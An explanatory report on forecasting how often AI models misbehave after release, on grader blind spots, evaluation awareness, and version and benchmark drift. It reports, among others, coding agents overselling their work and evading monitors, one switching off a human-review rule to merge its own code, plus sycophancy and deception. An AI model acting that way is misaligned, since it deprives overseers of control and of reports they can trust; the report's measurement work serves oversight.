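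r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the simulated environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the period of use are the same and only the environment differs, simulated in one case and real in the other. The two errors can partly cancel. If the older conversations doubled a rate and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would be correct by luck.

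With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in calculator hacking (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8.4), which is plausible because the behaviour depends on how the model uses its browser. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software than the real product uses, a problem they say they have since fixed.

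This is encouraging, because a developer can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the researchers could make the diagnosis only after release, when they had GPT-5.4's own conversations, and they did not test the fix on a later release. The conversations also came from successive models in one series, which people used in broadly similar ways. A release with new tools could change the conversations much more. Rates can vary within a single release, so the choice of past weeks to sample also affects the forecast.

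### Who grades the forecasts

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using the same grader makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides any grading errors that affect both. If a grader detected only half of all fabricated facts, and the true rate was 400 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, it would measure 200 both times. The forecast would look perfect, although users would encounter twice as many fabrications as it predicted.

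The researchers used graders that OpenAI had previously validated. To detect deception, however, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model knew its claim was false. OpenAI reports that monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, largely from such reasoning) is lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If graders miss more deception in newer models, they will miss it in both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two will not reveal the problem.

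The results also apply to only part of ChatGPT's use, because the researchers left out business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They simulated only one reply per conversation, although preliminary experiments with several replies did not improve the forecasts much. The method cannot measure failures too rare to appear in the sample.

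OpenAI was also assessing its own method in this study, using data that outsiders cannot see. No other developer appears to have published a comparable test on its own users' conversations, and no independent group appears to have replicated this one.

### Whether the model notices

One advantage of starting from real conversations is that they contain few signs of a test. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for metagaming, the broader kind of reasoning about scoring or oversight described earlier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports these rates:

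| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% | 98.89% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% to 76.03% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The traditional tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

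Models mention evaluations slightly less often in the simulation than in real deployment. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to do so when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that the simulation contains fewer such surprises. If so, the lower rates are partly due to the simulation not being realistic enough.

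Low evaluation awareness removes only one source of error. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21 even though the method gives models little reason to suspect a test. The figures also come from chat, and OpenAI's study of Codex found that models suspected an evaluation much more often in real programming work.

### Agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because a single session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. The developer can rarely restore all those systems to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as a data leak.

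The researchers solved this by having another model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 continue them before GPT-5.5 was released. When GPT-5.5 ran a command, GPT-5.4 wrote the response the tool would probably have given. To make the responses realistic, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

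A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. But the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have had the same blind spots as the tool simulator. The researchers had also spent eight rounds tuning the simulator to deceive the judge, although they strengthened the judge between rounds.

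In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools. It misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, roughly within the margin of error. This supports the claim that the simulated environment is realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

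OpenAI has nevertheless begun to use the method. For GPT-5.5's system card, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content by having GPT-5.5 continue recent conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI cautions that these estimates reflect a particular point in time.

### Whether outsiders can do this

Independent evaluators do not have a developer's private conversations, so the researchers repeated their simulations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

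Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's recent data, with a mean symmetric multiplicative error of 2.44 compared with 1.75, but they were still informative. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use such forecasts to see which failures are common and which are rare, but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

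Some individual errors were also much larger than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

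Forecasts based on WildChat were worst in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The exact figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, but forecasts for these six were also significantly worse on a second measure. This is to be expected, since about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

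Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. A bigger difficulty may be that Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safeguards as in ChatGPT, while an outsider who uses the API may be testing a different system. An outsider would also need access to the unreleased model to make a forecast before release.

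Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different developers. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.973.

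This agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary conversations. It might mean that everyday misbehaviour predicts behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores also depend largely on common faults such as made-up facts. An OpenAI model judging its competitors may also favour its own family. The comparison did not include the developers' real rates, so agreement between the two tests does not show that either predicts what happened after release.

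Outsiders can also measure misbehaviour directly in real sessions that users have made public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, did this with about 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. Claude Opus 5 checked the sessions for "overselling", where the agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a test or review process without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged every verdict that a case was severe.

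| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce: all cases | Transluce: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule requiring human review, merged its own code and then switched the rule back on. The rates depend heavily on who was using the agent and how. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules that the agents could break. Without those cases, the severe rate in SWE-chat would have been roughly 1%.

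A forecast of the rates in Transluce's own sessions based on the SWE-chat figures would have been wrong by a factor of 6 for overselling and 21 for monitor evasion. Differences in the mix of models and in the tasks may explain part of this gap, since an agent cannot evade a review in a session that does not require one. Transluce also warns against comparing models, because people used different models for different tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page likewise explains that only one system answered each prompt.

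Transluce's study measures what released agents have already done, so it is not a forecast, but its results could be used to check one. Public coding sessions could also be a better starting point than WildChat for simulating agents. An outside group could have a new model continue SWE-chat sessions with simulated tools, publish the expected rates, and then repeat the measurement on later sessions. The group would still have to show that its simulated tools are realistic, without the internal records and network access that OpenAI's researchers had.

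## Systems and tests that change between releases

An outside group that forecasts a coding agent's behavior and checks the forecast against later sessions has to know that those sessions came from the agent it tested. The agent's name is not enough to establish this, because a provider can change almost every part of an AI system without renaming it. Evaluators also revise their tests, so when two scores taken six months apart differ, the cause may be a change in the system, the test or both.

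### What counts as the same system

Seven parts of an AI system affect the reply a customer gets, and most of them can change without notice:

| Part | Example of a change | Can it change under the same name? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or compression to save money | Yes, under a general name; a dated version name implies that they stay fixed |
| System prompt | New instructions about tone | Yes |
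| Tools | A search tool starts using a different index | Yes |
| Harness | The agent gets more memory or an extra attempt | Yes, unless the customer runs its own harness |
| Safeguards | A stricter filter | Yes |
| Routing | Some requests go to a smaller model at busy times | Yes |
| Serving software | The provider moves the model to different chips | Yes |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "version drift" for cases where the provider delivers the same model differently, for example with new filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider removes or replaces the model. In both cases the customer keeps using the same name, and nothing in the replies reveals the change.

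*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting such changes, counts two services as the same system only if they give the same distribution of replies to every possible prompt. Few claims about AI systems need a definition this strict, since a tiny amount of further training would make the system count as different without any customer noticing. For the software company's claim about accepted repairs, the agent is the same as long as nothing that affects its repairs has changed. A new filter on biology questions probably makes no difference to that claim, but it would invalidate an earlier estimate of how often the model refuses such questions.

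*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests a simple way to measure how much an update matters. The developer keeps a fixed set of requests, runs it on both versions and calculates

D = P(outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version)

The outcomes in *RADE* are decisions such as answering, declining or handing the request to a person, but the formula also works when the outcomes are pass and fail. Suppose the company's supplier updates the bug-fixing agent. On the 200 test bugs, the updated agent fails 10 that it used to fix and fixes 10 that it used to fail. Its score is still 70%, but D is 10%, and the company has 20 bugs to look at.

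Some of those 20 may have changed by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The company should run the old version twice before the update. If those two runs differ on 3% of the bugs, a D of 10% probably reflects a real change, but if they differ on 9%, the update may have had no effect.

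### Variation within one release

In OpenAI's data from ChatGPT, rates of misbehaviour varied even within a single release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares how much the rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied from week to week within a release with how much it changed between one release and the next. For the median category, the variation within a release was larger. This suggests that the system, its users, or both changed while the release name stayed the same.

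Above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, and the largest changes came with new models. For example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A new release can therefore greatly affect the rates of a few kinds of misbehaviour, but for most others the choice of week makes more difference.

The comparison does not show what caused the variation within releases. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so the system changed even within a release. Users' requests also changed over time. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of the time it was in use.

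Chance may also account for some of the variation. If the weekly rates come from the study's sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a typical week contains about 27,000. Ten of the 20 categories occurred at most 16 times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2, which would be about four cases a week or fewer. With so few cases, the measured rate could easily triple by chance, from two cases one week to six the next.

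Even so, the result is a reason to put a date on any claim about a released model. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period before each release, and they now think using only the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute about a model changing over time concerns GPT-4 in 2023, when many users believed it had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on four kinds of task. On one of these, judging whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

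Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found the flaw and described it in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's default answer had changed but its ability had not.

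The March version's written reasoning made it look more capable than it was. In one reply, the model listed all the primes it needed to divide by and stated that none divided the number, but it never did the divisions.

Chen and his co-authors then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. On a balanced test like this,

accuracy = (accuracy on primes + accuracy on composites) / 2

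and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, when it called about 99% of the numbers composite. The apparent fall of 95 percentage points therefore became a fall of 33.

The revised figures support only part of the critique. The June version was giving a default answer. But if the March version was still right about 97.6% of the primes, its overall score of 84.0% means it was also right about roughly 70% of the composites, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. In a set that included even numbers and multiples of five, a model could identify many composites without much arithmetic.

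A fall of 33 points is still large, but it does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. Its answers averaged 821 characters in March but only about four in June, when it usually wrote just "No". A different prompt might have made the June version reason again. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote in October that the model now responded differently to certain prompts, and that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

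The share of GPT-4's code-writing answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their revised paper and resubmitted the code, the June version's pass rate rose from 10% to about 70%, so the fall did not reflect weaker programming. But a product built on the March prompt would still have stopped working if it ran the model's output directly.

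Other changes were improvements. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and the success rate of a well-known jailbreak fell from 78% to 31%. Not every behaviour drifts. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent responses on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

The study also compared model versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. It shows that successive versions can differ greatly, but it does not show that OpenAI changed either version after labelling it.

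### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Finding unannounced changes requires testing the same named service repeatedly, which is expensive with a full benchmark. One project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Before a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this to get two batches of replies from different times. The difference between the batches is

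S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and the later batch. Averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider's computers process other customers' requests at the same time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year for each service at GPT-4.1's prices.

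The researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which several companies host. They flagged none in 19 OpenAI services. The researchers could not confirm the changes. The providers that replied to their questions declined to give details, although one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

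The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported them. Safeguards can also change without triggering an alarm, because a filter that reacts only to dangerous requests would leave the reply to "x" unchanged.

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's ordinary replies. It involves finding inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly equally likely to come next. With randomness set to its minimum, the model gives the same answer every time unless two tokens are tied. Even a small change to the weights will usually break a tie, so if an input that used to produce two different answers now produces only one, that is a sign that something has changed.

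The later study monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, or about 2.4 changes per service per year. The earlier study's rate was 0.86, but the two rates are not comparable because the studies used different methods and selected services differently. The later study concentrated on cheap services, which may change more often. One of the eight changes matched a public announcement, which is better confirmation than the earlier study had.

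These methods detect that a service has changed, but not whether the change came from the weights or the hardware, or whether any user would notice. They are so sensitive that many of the changes they detect will not affect the claim an evaluator cares about. The evaluator still has to rerun the relevant test after each detection.

A dishonest provider could also evade the monitoring by recognising specially constructed queries and sending only those to the model it claims to offer, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. This resembles evaluation awareness, except that the provider rather than the model recognises the test, so a more honest model would not solve the problem.

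There is less direct evidence that unannounced changes affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months, using a model name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The study suggests a silent change in infrastructure as the cause, but a single failure could easily come from ordinary randomness in the model's output.

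### When the tested system is not the one people use

A model's reported score can come from a different version than the one released. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported second place on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, but Meta released different weights for download. The released version ranked about 32nd when LMArena later tested it. Both rankings may have been accurate, but anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the first one relied on a test of a different version.

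OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 before release, but the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The product was still called GPT-4o throughout, but earlier results under that name did not reflect the new problem.

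In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This was the change that Chauvin and colleagues could confirm. Together AI had listed it in its public changelog, but customers who relied on the model's name would have kept citing test results for a model they were no longer using.

Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An ordinary benchmark could easily miss a fault like this. If it halved the bug-fixing agent's success rate, from 70% to 35%, on 16% of requests, the overall rate would fall only to about 64%, within the 6-point margin of error of a 200-task test.

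*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that published evaluations no longer support claims about a product if the system described in the compliance document differs from the one customers receive. This can happen even when the document contains no false statements, as long as nobody is required to update it.

### One model, two scores

An evaluator's choice of harness can also unintentionally change the system being tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task.

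The same Astra model received both scores. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all with the same harness. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would attribute to Astra's weights an advantage that came from the surrounding software.

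Some harness changes have smaller effects. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to a new harness, it tested several models on both the old and new ones. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher with the new one. Because the effect differs between models, an evaluator cannot correct for a new harness by adding the same number of points to every score.

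### When the test changes

METR made this move in January 2026 and revised its tasks at the same time. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so the total rose from 170 to 228. Many of the updates and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could easily cheat on.

The revision changed models' estimated time horizons by between −57% and +55%, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 also looked faster, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the revised test measures a slightly different quantity.

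METR still had a good reason to revise its tasks, because the best models were passing nearly all of the old ones. Under the old tasks, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR reduced this to 2.3 times by increasing the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. However, it had timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The improvement was also short-lived, since METR's 16-hour warning in May concerned the new tasks.

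A score can change even when the tasks and the model's answers do not. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve to data. The correction cut time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published that month. A model with a published horizon of 320 minutes could therefore drop to 256 without being rerun. Anyone comparing a January figure with an April one has to check which method produced each.

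Contamination, as with SWE-bench Verified, changes a test more gradually. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested code writing with the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website. Solutions to these problems had first appeared in December 2022, which made them a reasonable choice for the models of that time. By 2026, the solutions would have been public for three years, so a higher score from a model trained then would be weak evidence of progress.

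*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set can reveal when improvement on the permanent set comes from familiarity with its requests. But each fresh set may be harder or easier than the last, which is the same problem METR had with its new tasks.

### Linking an old series to a new one

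To connect an old test with a new one, evaluators run some of the same models on both. The relationship between these models' scores on the two tests shows how to convert one scale to the other.

For example, METR has published time horizons for five models from 2025 on both its old and new tasks, and the new values are on average 1.23 times the old ones (geometric mean). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old tasks, but METR did not publish a new one in January. Multiplying 122 by 1.23 gives an estimate of about 150 minutes on the new tasks.

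The conversion factor of 1.23 works only for models similar to those used to calculate it. For the two versions of GPT-4, the new values were only about half the old ones, so applying the factor to a model from 2023 would move its estimate in the wrong direction. The factor is also uncertain for recent models, since the five ratios range from 1.07 to 1.55.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a substantially different harness, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new estimates for later models, without rescaling. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. But if the three oldest models would also have scored lower on the new tasks, as GPT-4 did, the doubling time on the new scale would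 be somewhat shorter.

Rerunning models can also separate the effect of new tasks from that of a new harness, provided that the evaluator tries all four combinations. METR did this for o3, with these estimated time horizons:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the harness lowered the estimate by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 23% with the old harness and 53% with the new one. The confidence intervals are wide, but the comparison fits METR's conclusion that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the revision. If METR had run only the new tasks with the new harness, it could not have separated the two effects.

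When a provider retires a model or points its name to a different one, evaluators can no longer run the old model on later tests.

### When a change requires a new test

Providers constantly adjust prompts and serving software, so retesting a system after every change would be impractical. Regulators have to decide which changes require retesting, and they have done so differently.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a developer that signs sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks to society at large are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the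 explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents, and developments that weaken the external validity of earlier evaluations.

If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed.

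Manufacturers of medical devices normally need a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specified future changes when it authorises the device. In its 2024 guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, the FDA asks for a description of each planned modification, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The protocol includes the performance criteria that the modified device must meet. The manufacturer can release an update without applying again only if it follows the plan and the update meets these criteria. A change outside the plan may require a new application.

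The Code and an FDA plan differ mainly in who decides that a change matters, and when. The Code sets no numerical threshold and lets the developer judge whether a change is material, often when a new product is ready for release. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer commits to criteria before it knows how the updated version will perform. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, much as preregistration does for a forecast.

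However, the FDA's approach depends on the software having a narrow purpose. A manufacturer can list the likely changes to software that looks for tumours in scans and say how accurate it must remain. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with it, so the Code's broader triggers suit that developer better. A business that uses such a model for a single job is closer to the manufacturer. The software company could require its supplier to rerun the 200 bug fixes after any change to the weights, tools or harness, and to keep the old version if the score falls below an agreed level.

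Neither approach would necessarily have caught the earlier problems. Anthropic's serving faults were unintended, so a rule about testing changes before release would not have applied, and only monitoring could have revealed them sooner. The GPT-4o update was deliberate, but a developer might have argued that a more agreeable tone did not change the risks the Code covers. A change control plan would have stopped the update only if it had included a criterion for sycophancy.

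## How evaluators can publish validation for a stated period

Retesting an updated system shows how the new version performs on the test, but not whether the test predicts what happens in use. Checking whether it does requires period-specific validation, a dated comparison of predictions with outcomes for a named claim, domain, release stage and system version. The validation expires on a stated date or after a stated event, such as a change to the model's weights. The software company's forecast of accepted repairs from January to March was a simple private example, and a supplier could publish the same kind of comparison for all its customers.

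### Temporal validation in medicine

Doctors use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk, such as the risk of dying after heart surgery. Researchers validate these models internally, on the population they used to develop the model, and externally, on new patients. Temporal validation uses new patients from the same place at a later time, and is the closest parallel to checking an AI forecast after release.

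Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody can validate a clinical prediction model once and for all. Patients and measurement methods vary between hospitals and change over time. Every model therefore has an expiry date, although researchers rarely state one.

One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died, so its estimate had risen from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the real rate.

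EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before. Its c-statistic, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so checking only the ranking would have missed the problem. OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings was similarly useful for comparing models but gave the wrong rates.

Measurements can also change without anyone noticing. In a study of patients with ovarian tumours, the share who reported using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician examined them, and the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. An AI evaluator has the same problem if the instructions for the grading model change between the forecast and the outcome.

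*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for use with patients. An AI supplier should state the result instead of calling a forecast "validated", for example that its forecast for customer support in March was within a factor of two of the real rate.

### What to publish

Suppose that the supplier of the billing-complaints system wants to forecast how often it will promise customers refunds they are not entitled to. All the details in this example are invented:

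| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and domain | Improper refund promises in customer support |
| Stage and version | General release of version 3.2, with its prompt, tools and filters as of 1 March 2027 |
| Forecast | 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, filed on 20 February 2027 at 09:00 UTC |
| Measure | Cases flagged by a named grading model, with instructions fixed on the filing date |
| Period | 8 March to 4 April 2027 |
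| Version history | New system prompt on 29 March; no other changes |
| Sample and exclusions | 100,000 conversations chosen at random, 25,000 a week; none with attachments or from customers who opted out |
| Outcomes by domain | Billing: 15 cases in 60,000 conversations; technical support: 3 in 40,000 |
| Outcomes by week | 3, 3, 4 and 8 cases |
| Error | 18 cases against a forecast of 10, or 1.8 times as many |
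| Missed categories | Promises of phone calls that nobody had scheduled |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the weights, tools or refund policy change |

Much of this follows *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which registered its categories, scoring rule and measurement window in advance. The window ran from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release.

The supplier should record the exact time of filing because "before release" can be ambiguous. The OpenAI researchers sampled conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, which implies a release on 5 March. But they describe a forecast filed on 6 March as preceding the release. Time zones or a gradual rollout might explain the discrepancy, and timestamps for the filing and the release would show which came first.

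The unit of counting also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the published figure does not show how often they would have received a harmful one.

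The entry for missed categories should state how often a new kind of misbehaviour could occur and still escape notice. For OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, the limit was about 3 cases per 100,000 conversations. With a sample of 100,000 conversations, the same audit could rule out only kinds that occur at least about 20 times per 100,000, which is twice the rate that the supplier forecast for refunds.

### Reading the result

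A 95% interval around the 18 observed cases helps show whether the forecast of 10 was wrong or 18 was just bad luck. If cases occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the interval is about 10.7 to 28.4. If the true rate were 10.7, the chance of seeing 18 or more cases would be only 2.5%, and if it were 28.4, the chance of seeing 18 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The forecast of 10 falls just outside this interval.

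But the forecast has its own margin of error. If it came from 10 cases in 100,000 simulated conversations, a gap at least as large as 10 versus 18 cases would occur about 18% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The supplier should therefore publish both the forecast and the number of cases it is based on.

The version history helps explain the gap. Before the prompt changed on 29 March, there were 10 cases in 75,000 conversations, or about 13 per 100,000 (interval 6.4 to 24.5), which is consistent with the forecast. In the last week, under the new prompt, there were 8 cases in 25,000, or 32 per 100,000 (interval 13.8 to 63). The new prompt may have made the system worse, but even if it had no effect, the last week would contain at least 8 of the 18 cases about 6% of the time.

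A supplier that published only a total could hide large errors. Suppose it forecast 40 cases in billing and 40 in technical support, and observed 20 and 60. The total of 80 would match the forecast, although the billing forecast was twice the real number and the technical support forecast was a third too low. Similarly, if the 20 cases occurred in March and the 60 in April, a two-month total would hide the threefold increase.

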